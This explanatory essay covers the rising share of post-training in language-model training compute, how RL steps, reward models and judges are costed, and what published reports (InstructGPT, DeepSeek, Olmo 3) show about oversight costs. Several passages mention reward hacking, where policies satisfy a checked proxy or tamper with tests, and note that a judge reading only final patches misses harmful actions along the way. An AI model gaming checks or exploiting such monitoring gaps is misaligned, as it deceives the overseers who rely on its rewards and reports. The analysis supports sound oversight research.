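# The growing share of post-training in AI training compute, and what it does to the cost of oversight

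## The stages of training and how their compute is counted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train one in two phases. During pretraining, the network processes trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to better predict each token from the ones before it. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the predictor into a model that answers questions, writes programs or carries out tasks. Both phases use computing power, or compute, but until a few years ago post-training used only about a percent or two of the total. Its share grew with the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024. Much of their ability comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a form of post-training in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and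 training makes high-scoring answers more likely. By some accounts, post-training now uses about as much compute as pretraining.

The growing share of post-training matters for AI safety because many methods for overseeing what a model learns are applied during post-training. People or other models check the model's answers, and the checking takes compute too. How much a check adds to the cost of a model therefore depends on the size of post-training. The measured size depends on where one draws the line between the phases and on whether one counts arithmetic operations, chip time or money.

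### One model through the stages

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, is one of the few developers that publish enough to follow a model's training from start to finish. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, including how many days and chips each stage took.

Pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar text. Next came "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, then training on another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents, so that the model could handle long inputs. The result was a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and may respond with a question about the capital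 of Germany.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model still predicts the next token, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good answers to imitate. The Olmo team used about 2.25 million examples with written-out reasoning and took much of that reasoning from the existing models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

Preference training shows the model two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In the form that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022, people compared answers, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their judgments, and RL then trained the first model to raise its predicted score. The Olmo team instead used direct preference optimization, which trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, credits this method with 80% or more of the final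 performance at far lower cost. For Olmo 3's 200,000 pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote each preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote each rejected answer. No person judged the pairs, on the assumption that the larger model would usually do better. Training on the pairs raised the average benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter development version from 70.3 to 72.9, while training it to imitate only the preferred answers lowered the score to 64.5.

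The last stage is RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program decides whether an answer is right. For a mathematics problem the program compares the result with a reference answer, and for code it runs test cases. Another language model scored the open-ended chat answers, so not every reward was strictly verifiable. Each step used eight answers to each of 128 prompts. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward of its group of eight. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, the group provides no training signal and the software drops it. The run lasted 750 steps, or 768,000 answers. The team later extended it to 2,300 steps and stopped because it ran out of compute, before performance had levelled off. This stage gives overseers a particular reason to worry because,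 as *What Broke & Why* warns, the model will learn to satisfy a proxy for the goal if that is all the program checks.

### Where post-training begins

The word "post-training" came from OpenAI. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) dates its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The term became more widely used in 2024, when training recipes expanded beyond InstructGPT's three steps and learning from human feedback became one method among several. OpenAI describes post-training as the way it builds human choice into its models. Lambert defines it more broadly, as any techniques that make a base model more useful for later tasks. Both definitions are based on purpose, and neither specifies which tokens count as pre-training and which as post-training.

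Midtraining is hard to classify. *OctoThinker* (2025) finds no agreed definition, and cites a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically smaller than pretraining, larger than fine-tuning, and with some data formatted as instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) treats it as a warm-up for post-training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests choosing midtraining data to suit the RL that follows. It cites controlled experiments in which shifting part of a fixed compute budget to midtraining substantially improved how well the gains from RL generalised.

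The Olmo team counts midtraining as part of the base model, although it put instructions and reasoning traces into the midtraining data specifically to prepare for post-training. One midtraining run covered 100 billion tokens, more than twice the 45.2 billion of the fine-tuning run, and the team made two such runs and merged the results. Counting midtraining as post-training would increase post-training compute several-fold without any change to the training itself.

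Synthetic data raise a similar problem. Olmo 3 imitated reasoning written by other models, but the compute used to train those models and generate the reasoning is not part of Olmo 3's own training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, noted in 2025 that fine-tuning on reasoning from other models makes it ambiguous what should count as reasoning training. A model with a tiny RL stage may depend on a large RL stage in another model's training.

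Distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the behaviour of another, makes it especially hard to decide which compute to count. Lambert describes a 2026 recipe, used for MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek V4 among others, in which a developer trains several specialist models by fine-tuning and RL and then distils them into one. Counting only the last step would miss most of the compute. It seems right to include the specialists' training when the same developer trained them for this purpose, but it is less clear how to count the compute behind a teacher model downloaded from another company.

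The EU's AI Act ties some duties to training compute, so regulators have had to choose what to count. The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July include pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. For a distilled model, they also include the original model's compute, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. This broad count suits a regulator who wants no model to evade a threshold, but measuring how much compute a developer used for its own post-training requires a narrower one.

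### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For each token that passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters costs about 2N FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. For D tokens, then:

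- training on text: about 6 × N × D
- generating or scoring text: about 2 × N × D

The first rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the method behind its database of models, also uses it. Repeated text counts each time the model reads it. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, N counts only the active parameters. If a model has 100 billion parameters and uses 10 billion of them on any one token, training takes 60 billion FLOP per token, compared with 600 billion for a dense model of the same size.

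Olmo 3 is dense, so all 32 billion parameters count. Its first pretraining phase comes to

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The two midtraining runs and the long-document phase bring the base model to about 1.11 × 10²⁴.

One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying chip time by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the fraction of that peak the work achieves. The first phase ran for 9.5 days on 512 H100 chips and 35 days on 1,024, or 40,704 chip-days. An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision used, and the team measured 41% utilisation. The product is 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over a third more than the first estimate. Much of the gap is lost time, because the chip-days include crashes and restarts, while the 41% applies to training at full speed. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines includes both methods. Epoch AI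 prefers to count operations where it can, because utilisation figures are often guesses.

The short rule tends to undercount RL on long answers by more than it undercounts pretraining. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) explains that the rule leaves out the part of attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, whose compute grows with the length of the text. In the fuller formula of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, with a standard network shape, the missing term equals the context length divided by twelve times the network's width, as a fraction of the 2N that the rule keeps. For a network 5,120 units wide, that is 13% at 8,192 tokens, the context length used in Olmo 3's pretraining, and 53% at 32,768 tokens, the longest answer allowed in its RL. The undercount is smaller for Olmo 3 itself, because three in four of its layers use only the most recent 4,096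 tokens.

### Ratio, share and unit

Writers use two different fractions to describe post-training compute and do not always say which they mean. The post-training ratio is post-training compute divided by pretraining compute. The post-training share is post-training compute divided by the total. A ratio r corresponds to a share of r / (1 + r). The difference hardly mattered while post-training was small, since a ratio of 10% is a share of 9.1%. But a ratio of 100% is a share of 50%, and a share of 75% means that post-training used three times as much compute as pretraining.

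The size of a training stage relative to the base model's training can depend heavily on whether compute is counted in FLOP or GPU-hours. In Olmo 3's original 750 steps of RL, the answers averaged 14,628 tokens, for a total of 11.2 billion. For a model with N parameters and D tokens, generating the answers took 2ND FLOP and training on them took 6ND, together about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, excluding discarded answers and the judge model. That is 0.26% of the FLOP used to train the base model. The same run occupied 224 chips for about five days, or 26,900 GPU-hours, which is 2.6% of the base model's 1.04 million. The percentage is ten times higher in GPU-hours largely because chips that generate text run far below their peak arithmetic speed.

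If only the chips in use are priced, at $2 per hour each, the ratio stays at 2.6%. Ettinger and colleagues instead price the whole cluster of 1,024 chips for all 56 days of the project, which comes to $2.75 million. Counted that way, RL took five days and base training took 47, a ratio of 11%. Dollar figures can also include expenses that GPU-hours leave out, such as the rented cloud service that ran Olmo 3's code tests. Developers pay for chips and time, so GPU-hours and dollars measure cost more accurately than FLOP does. FLOP is easier to estimate from outside, but it will usually make RL look cheaper than it was.

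The sum of pretraining and post-training compute is the right measure of what training consumed, but none of these totals measures ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues that post-training may yield more capability per unit of compute than pretraining, which would make the sum an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do.

The cost of a safety method affects what Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called training competitiveness. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asked whether a team with a reasonable lead could train a system by each proposed method without losing its entire lead. (Whether the finished system would be good enough to use is a separate question, which he called performance competitiveness.) The test sets no fixed percentage, and a team far ahead can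 spend more than one in a close race. Hubinger thought that full-scale RL might fail the test when compared with plain language modelling, because RL must keep collecting fresh data from the model and learns little from each sample. He added that the comparison would not matter if powerful systems needed RL anyway. Developers have since adopted RL on a large scale for their own reasons, so a safer method now has to compete with training that already includes it. The larger post-training is, the more a safeguard that multiplies its cost adds to the total. Doubling the cost of post-training adds about 1% to the total training cost when post-training costs 1% as much as pre-training, and 50% when the two cost the same.

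## What a reinforcement learning step costs, with its reward model and critic

A token of RL takes more compute than a token of pretraining because an RL run has to generate its own training data. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which each update changes the policy (the model being trained), and the changed policy generates the next batch of answers. Each complete answer, or sequence of actions if the task involves tools, is a rollout. A developer who added a check to every rollout in a run like Olmo 3's original one would have to perform 768,000 checks.

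### Counting one step

InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which typically involves four models: the policy, a reward model, a value critic and a reference model (*Jet-RL*, 2026). Under the two rules from the previous section, generating or reading text takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training on it takes 6. The count below assumes that each model has N parameters and that a rollout is T tokens long. It ignores prompts, attention and repeated updates on the same rollout.

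First the policy generates the rollout one token at a time, which takes 2NT FLOP. The reward model then processes the rollout and returns a single score, which takes another 2NT. If a program can check the answer instead, scoring takes almost no compute.

Whether training should encourage an answer depends on how its reward compares with what the policy usually gets on that prompt. A reward of 0.8, for example, is poor if the policy usually gets 0.9. The value critic therefore predicts the expected reward, and the advantage is roughly the actual reward minus that prediction. The critic processes the rollout (2NT) and then trains on the result to improve its predictions (6NT), for a total of 8NT. The reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before RL, processes the rollout to compute how likely the old policy would have been to write each token (2NT). Training penalises the policy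 for moving too far from those probabilities. Finally, the policy trains on the rollout (6NT).

| Part of the step | FLOP per rollout |
|---|---|
| Generation | 2NT |
| Reward model | 2NT |
| Reference model | 2NT |
| Value critic (predict, then train) | 8NT |
| Policy update | 6NT |
| **All five** | **20NT** |
| **Generation and update only, with a rule-based reward** | **8NT** |

Two published derivations support parts of this count. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, calculate 10NT for generation, reference model and update, or 8NT without the reference model. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also arrives at 8NT. One of its recipes trained a model of about 7 billion parameters for 50 RL steps, each with 128 prompts, eight rollouts per prompt and an average of 4,200 tokens per rollout. This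 took 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about half as much as the preceding fine-tuning. Neither derivation includes a reward model or a critic, but the compute for both can be calculated with the same two rules.

At 8NT, an RL token takes a third more compute than a pretraining token, and at 20NT it takes more than three times as much. With a full set of PPO models, each as large as the policy, Olmo 3's original RL run would have used about 0.65% of the base model's FLOP instead of 0.26%. But the supporting models can be much smaller than the policy. OpenAI's largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion parameters, while its reward model and critic had 6 billion each and together added only about 0.34NT.

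The simplifications mostly lead to underestimates of the compute RL uses. PPO often trains on the same batch several times, and each extra pass adds 6NT for the policy and another 6NT for a full-size critic. Long rollouts can also fill a chip's memory. To save memory when training the open-weight model Beam, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes discarding the network's intermediate results and recalculating them during the update, which takes roughly one more forward pass, or 2NT.

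Leaving prompts out of the count matters most for agents, models that use tools over many turns to complete a task. Each turn resubmits the growing history. The software can reuse most of its earlier work, but has to redo it when an update changes the policy's weights. For much of Beam's run, the policy had to process more new input tokens than it generated, even though stored results covered over 94% of the input. If the policy processes as many new input tokens as it generates, the rollout phase takes 4NT operations instead of 2NT.

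### Replacing the critic with a group average

At 8NT, a full-size critic costs more than the policy update itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. The average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt takes the critic's place, as it did for Olmo 3. For answer i with reward rᵢ, the formula in Shen and colleagues is

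advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose that two of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. (Olmo 3 skipped the division.) Using the group average loses some detail because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whereas a critic can estimate the value of individual steps. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of RL systems by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, reports that methods of this kind have become mainstream. In the researchers' production runs, a group usually has 16 answers.

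Without a reward model or reference model, a PPO rollout takes 16NT of compute and a GRPO rollout takes 8NT. GRPO uses more compute per prompt, 128NT for a group of 16, but the policy trains on all 16 answers. A batch of 1,024 rollouts takes the same compute whether it contains one answer to each of 1,024 prompts or eight answers to each of 128. With a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups reduce the variety of prompts, but GRPO still avoids the critic's compute.

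Losing that variety seems to do little harm. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) define sampling compute as the number of problems per batch times the number of rollouts per problem times the number of updates. They varied all three in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off, and it levelled off earlier on hard problems. Using 2,048 rollouts brought no gain over 512. The number of different problems in a batch mattered less, within a broad range.

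Olmo 3's software dropped groups in which every answer received the same reward. Replacing such groups takes extra compute. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight answers will be right in 43% of groups. Replacing those groups brings generation to 3.5NT for each rollout that reaches the update, so the step takes 9.5NT instead of 8NT.

Moving from PPO with a reward model to GRPO with a rule-based reward removes the reward model, through which human judgment entered training. It also reduces the compute needed for the rest of the step, so adding a reward model back for oversight would increase the total by a larger percentage. A reward model the same size as the policy adds 11% to the compute of an 18NT step and 25% to that of an 8NT step.

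### What a judge adds

A generative judge is a language model that reads a rollout and writes an assessment before giving a score. If it is as large as the policy and writes as much as it reads, it uses 2NT of compute to read and another 2NT to write. This adds 50% to an 8NT step, or 20% to a 20NT step.

For a judge with M parameters that writes J tokens and repeats the whole judgment k times, the cost per rollout is 2M × k × (T + J). As a fraction of an 8NT step, this is

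oversight overhead = (M / N) × k × (1 + J / T) / 4.

| Judge's size | Length of judgment | Judgments per rollout | Added FLOP | Overhead on 8NT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as policy | a score only | 1 | 2NT | 25% |
| same as policy | a tenth of the rollout | 1 | 2.2NT | 27.5% |
| same as policy | equal to the rollout | 1 | 4NT | 50% |
| a tenth of policy | equal to the rollout | 1 | 0.4NT | 5% |
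| ten times policy | equal to the rollout | 1 | 40NT | 500% |
| same as policy | equal to the rollout | 8 | 32NT | 400% |
| same as policy | equal to the rollout | 32 | 128NT | 1,600% |

Shortening the judgment saves a limited amount of compute, because the judge still has to read the rollout. Repeated judgments take less compute if the software stores the results of reading and reuses them. Eight judgments then take 18NT instead of 32NT, which is still more than twice the compute for the rest of the step. The same arithmetic applies to critique models and debate, in which models also read and write text.

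Using more compute on a judgment improves it, but the gain is small compared with the best single judgment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters. For each prompt, it writes principles for what a good answer should do, criticises the answers against them and scores each from 1 to 10. The method adds up the scores from repeated judgments, which differ because the model samples its words at random. On average across four benchmarks of how well a judge picks out better answers, one sampled judgment scored 67.9, eight scored 70.6 and 32 scored 71.0. A single judgment without random sampling scored 69.9, so sampling eight judgments took eight times the compute and added only 0.7 points.

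Using a second model to filter out unreliable judgments helped more, raising the score to 72.0 with eight judgments and 72.8 with 32. Liu and colleagues also report that on one of the benchmarks, 32 judgments from the 27-billion-parameter model roughly matched one from a model with 671 billion parameters. The 32 small-model judgments take about 23 times as many FLOP if all judgments are the same length, because the large model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 37 billion parameters per token.

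These benchmarks test the judge by itself, but what matters in RL is the policy it helps train. *RRC* (2026) tested ranking rollouts through repeated comparisons. Training took 13.2 hours instead of 10.5, and the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, rose from 35.8% to 38.7%. The paper also concludes that extra judging compute is not enough without a better way to turn judgments into rewards.

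*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges and found that the smaller, faster one produced the better policy. The larger was a generative judge with 8 billion parameters. The smaller was a "probe", a scorer built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and trained on 500 answers that GPT-4o had labelled, at a cost of about $2.43. The generative judge used 25 hours of judging time and the probe used 2.3. On a science test that GPT-4o graded, the policy trained with the probe scored 0.643, while the policy trained with the generative judge scored 0.594. Only the probe had been trained for this set of criteria, so the result is better evidence for the value of fitting a judge to its task than for any effect of size.

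### Where the time goes

The update takes three quarters of the FLOP in an 8NT step and generation takes one quarter, but these proportions nearly reverse when measured in time. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model with 32 H800 chips, 128 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. *HiPRAG* (2025) timed PPO, including a critic and a reference model, on a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching for documents.

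| | Generating | Scoring | Updating, reference model and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FLOP count, 8NT step* | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Gao and colleagues, mathematics | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Gao and colleagues, code | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| Gao and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter judge | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| *FLOP count, PPO without scoring* | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| *HiPRAG*, with judge | 64% | 13% | 23% |

Later measurements are similar. *EfficientRollout* (2026) puts generation at nearly 70% of the time on average, and *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it can take 70% of computational resources when rollouts are limited to 16,000 tokens. The share can be much higher, and it grows with rollout length. For 32-billion-parameter models, He and colleagues measured 84% on code and 91% on mathematics with the same limit, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 tokens or more. In one of their runs, the average answer grew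 from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens within 320 steps, so a timing from early in a run can understate the share later on.

In Gao and colleagues' mathematics run, generation took about three times as long as the update but used a third of the FLOP, so each operation took about nine times as long. *RL in the Wild* (2025) notes one reason, which is that generation is usually limited by memory, while training is limited by arithmetic. To write one token, the chip has to read every active parameter from memory, and it cannot start on the next token until this one is finished. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A parameter usually occupies two bytes and takes part in two operations per token, so a single rollout provides about one operation per byte. The chip would have to work on some 300 rollouts at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. Even 300 would not be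 enough, because the chip also has to read each rollout's stored record of earlier tokens. In training, all the tokens of a rollout are already known, so the chip can process thousands of them each time it reads the parameters.

The other main reason is that chips spend time waiting. In the runs of Gao and colleagues, three quarters of the answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the 16,000-token limit. The update could not start until the last answer was finished, so chips with short answers sat idle. In a study by He and colleagues, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. Agents make the problem worse because they also wait for their tools. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but about one in five training steps had at least one rollout that took more than six hours.

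Developers can reduce the waiting by running generation and updates at the same time on separate chips. Reflection AI did this with up to 1,920 chips for updates and 8,576 for generation. The drawback is that some of the training data come from an outdated policy. In Beam's case, the tokens were five updates old on average.

### From FLOP to GPU-hours

To convert FLOP into chip time, one divides by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation. If both stages use the same chips, the peak speed cancels out:

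ratio in GPU-hours = ratio in FLOP × (pretraining utilisation / RL utilisation).

If RL takes 10% as many FLOP as pretraining, and utilisation is 0.25 in pretraining and 0.10 in RL, then RL takes 10% × 0.25 / 0.10 = 25% as many GPU-hours. RL's share of the two stages combined is 9% in FLOP but 20% in GPU-hours.

Utilization is less certain for RL than for pretraining. To convert FLOP into dollars for Epoch AI's estimates of company budgets, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilization of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining. For RL, the main text gives 0.05 to 0.20 but the appendix gives 0.01 to 0.10, and the article does not explain the difference. At the geometric mean of each range, RL that uses 10% as many FLOP as pretraining takes about 23% as many GPU-hours with the main text's figures and about 72% with the appendix's.

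Direct measurements of utilisation over a whole RL step are rare. Reflection AI reports 18% to 21% for Beam's pretraining but nothing for its RL. The widely used training software veRL reports a figure during RL, but *Planner-R1* (2025) points out that it covers only the policy update, not generation. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), which models systems that serve language models to users, assumes that an H100 reaches 45% utilisation when reading a prompt and 30% when generating text. RL is unlikely to reach 30% during generation, because its chips spend so long waiting for the last rollouts to finish.

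If the policy update runs at a utilisation of 0.30, the timings above give a rough estimate for the whole step. In Gao and colleagues' mathematics run, the update did 6NT of the 8NT in 23% of the time, which puts the whole step at about 0.09. The same calculation for He and colleagues gives at most 0.06 on code, 0.04 on mathematics and 0.02 with the longest rollouts. Olmo 3's published figures give a similar result without that assumption, with about 0.03 for RL and 0.30 for the base model. Both of Epoch's ranges can therefore be right for some runs, but the appendix's range fits long rollouts better. Better scheduling can move a run from the lower range towards the higher one. Gao and colleagues' system roughly halved total training time, which would raise their 0.09 to about 0.2.

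### What a judge adds in time

Judges that write take much longer to run than models that only read, because hardware utilisation is low during generation. Suppose, in line with the mathematics run above, that an operation takes nine times as long when a model writes as when it reads or trains. A same-size reward model then adds about 8% to the time of an 8NT step and 25% to the FLOP. A same-size judge that writes as much as it reads adds about 83% to the time and 50% to the FLOP, which is ten times the reward model's added time and twice its added FLOP. Judgments are often shorter than the rollout, which narrows the gap. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) finds that generative reward models can be about five times slower than scalar ones in relatively controlled comparisons.

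The measured overhead of a judge ranges from a few percent to most of a step's time. The judge of Gao and colleagues, half the size of the policy, added about 8% to the time of the other stages. The one in *HiPRAG* added 15%, but it partly relied on OpenAI models running on OpenAI's own chips, and the timing excludes that compute. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison, because its two runs of a 7-billion-parameter policy differed only in whether a judge was active. The judge raised the time per step by 23%, from 110.5 to 135.5 seconds. *JURY-RL* (2026) measured an overhead of about 80 seconds on a step of about 100 for a 72-billion-parameter judge that scored only one answer for each of 128 questions. The paper's own method, which checks answers with formal proofs, initially added 200 seconds, though this overhead fell as the system reused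 stored results.

A judge can also run on chips that would otherwise be idle. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) added a model to an RL run to score written critiques. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the time per step rose from 156 to 289 seconds (85%) when scoring had to wait for generation to finish, but by only 26% when the two overlapped. For a 32-billion-parameter model, overlapping them reduced the increase from 33% to 17%. The overlap saves time but no FLOP, and it saves less time in a system that already keeps its chips busy.

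Another way to save compute is to judge fewer rollouts and read less of each one. In Beam's software and terminal tasks, the judge looked only at rollouts that had already passed their automated tests, and it read only the final patch (the change to the code). If the judge found cheating, such as tampering with the tests, the rollout got the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length. Reflection AI does not report how much compute the judge used, but a patch is usually far shorter than the full rollout, so the saving is probably large. However, such a judge can penalize only what shows up in the patch. If the policy does something harmful along the way but still delivers clean code, the reward does not change. Reflection did monitor the policy's written reasoning for signs of cheating, but chose not to train on what it found.

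## What published training reports show

Few developers publish how much compute each stage of training used, and those who do report it in different units. The table lists the main disclosures detailed enough to calculate a post-training ratio. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that releases its models' weights. Cursor makes a code editor and builds its Composer models by further training other developers' models. "Over" marks a lower bound, and "up to" marks a figure that includes some further pretraining.

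| Model | Pretraining | Post-training | Unit | Ratio | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 3,640 | 65 | petaflop/s-days | 1.8% | reward model, trial runs, human labelling |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 2,664,000 | 5,000 | GPU-hours | 0.2% | context extension (119,000), teacher model, research |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | 2,664,000 | 101,000 | GPU-hours | 3.8% | trial runs |
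| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2,664,000 | 147,000 | GPU-hours | 5.5% | trial runs |
| Olmo 3, late 2025, RL only | 1,040,000 | 26,900 | GPU-hours | 2.6% | fine-tuning, preference training, repeated runs |
| Olmo 3, all post-training | 47 | 9 | days | 19% | training of the models that wrote its data |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | not given | not given | "cost" | over 10% | unclear |
| Composer 1.5, early 2026 | not given | not given | "compute" | over 100% | unclear |
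| Composer 2, March 2026 | 25% | 75% | share of "compute" | up to 300% | split between further pretraining and RL |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | 15% | 85% | share of "compute" | up to 570% | split between further pretraining and RL |

The ratios rise steeply down the table, but the rows do not all use the same units, and the last three come from a company that did not pretrain its own base model. The DeepSeek rows are the easiest to compare with one another.

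### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-V3.2

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reports that pretraining GPT-3, the base model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter version took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and RL took 60. The paper concludes that making a model better aligned costs little compared with pretraining. That was true at this ratio, and an oversight scheme that doubled the compute for RL would have added only 1.6% to the total.

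DeepSeek's figures for V3 look even more heavily weighted toward pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 for extending the context length to 128,000 tokens, and 5,000 for post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, post-training cost $10,000 out of a total of $5.576 million. The context extension comes after the main pretraining run but before fine-tuning, so, like midtraining, it is hard to classify. Counting it as post-training would raise the ratio of post-training to pretraining GPU-hours from 0.2% to 4.7%.

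The pretraining figure is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so the short rule gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by another method and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reports for all of training. Checking the 5,000 hours of post-training in the same way would require knowing how many tokens they covered.

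Those 5,000 hours also leave out most of what gave V3 its reasoning ability. During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning into V3 from a teacher model in its R1 series. The count covers V3's training on that material but cannot include the RL that produced the teacher, because R1-Zero, the one model in the series trained by RL alone, took about twenty times as many hours. If the teacher took as many hours as R1-Zero, including them would raise V3's ratio to about 4%.

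DeepSeek published R1's own training cost only in September 2025, eight months after the model's release, in a revised version of the paper in *Nature*. R1-Zero ran for about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or 101,000 GPU-hours. The later stages of R1 took another 41,000, and generating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours would cost $294,000 at the same $2 per hour. It includes R1-Zero because, as Lambert explains, DeepSeek used that model to seed the reasoning behaviour of the full run. Both models started from the V3 base, so the total is best compared with V3's pretraining, and it equals 5.5% of those GPU-hours. The ratio in FLOP was probably a good deal lower, since RL uses the chips less efficiently.

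The December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 says the post-training budget was more than 10% of the pretraining cost, but does not define either cost. V3.2 descends from V3, and if the comparison is with V3's original pretraining run, 10% would be 266,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice what R1 took.

The DeepSeek figures are the best evidence in the open literature that the ratio of post-training to pre-training compute rose, because one company post-trained closely related models on a base of about the same size. Part of the jump from 0.2% for V3 to 5.5% for R1 arises because V3 learned reasoning from another model whose RL compute was left out of V3's figure, while R1's figure includes its own RL. The increase from R1 to V3.2 is harder to dismiss, although its size is unclear because "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 30%.

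### Olmo 3 and the cost of repeated runs

Olmo 3's final RL run took 2.6% as many GPU-hours as its base model, less than R1-Zero's 3.8%. But that figure covers only the first 750 steps, and the team later extended the run to 2,300. At the same rate per step, the longer run would have taken about 82,000 GPU-hours, or 8% of the base model's total. If the answers grew longer during training, the true figure is higher.

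The final run is also a smaller share of the work in post-training than in pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues allow about nine days for fine-tuning, preference training and RL together, compared with 47 for the base model. They ran each stage several times with different learning rates and other settings, because post-training theory, especially for RL, is too undeveloped to predict which settings will suit a new base model. Testing intermediate versions also took a larger share of the compute than in pretraining, because a reasoning model writes long answers to every benchmark question.

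Nine days out of 47 is a ratio of 19%, seven times the figure for RL in GPU-hours. Days overstate post-training's use of chips, because much of it ran on a fraction of the cluster. But they are a fair measure of how long the project had to wait, which may matter more to a developer in a race. The comparison suggests that DeepSeek's ratios, which cover only the official runs, would also rise if the company counted everything it tried. However, counting failed and exploratory pretraining runs would raise the pretraining total too, and no developer in the table has published both totals.

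### Why the 2026 reports are harder to use

Developers of open models routinely publish the number of parameters and pretraining tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI's model of that name has 32 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Estimating RL compute the same way requires the number of rollouts and their average length. Moonshot describes a large pipeline for generating agent tasks and a joint RL stage, but does not publish enough for an outsider to calculate the ratio of RL to pretraining compute.

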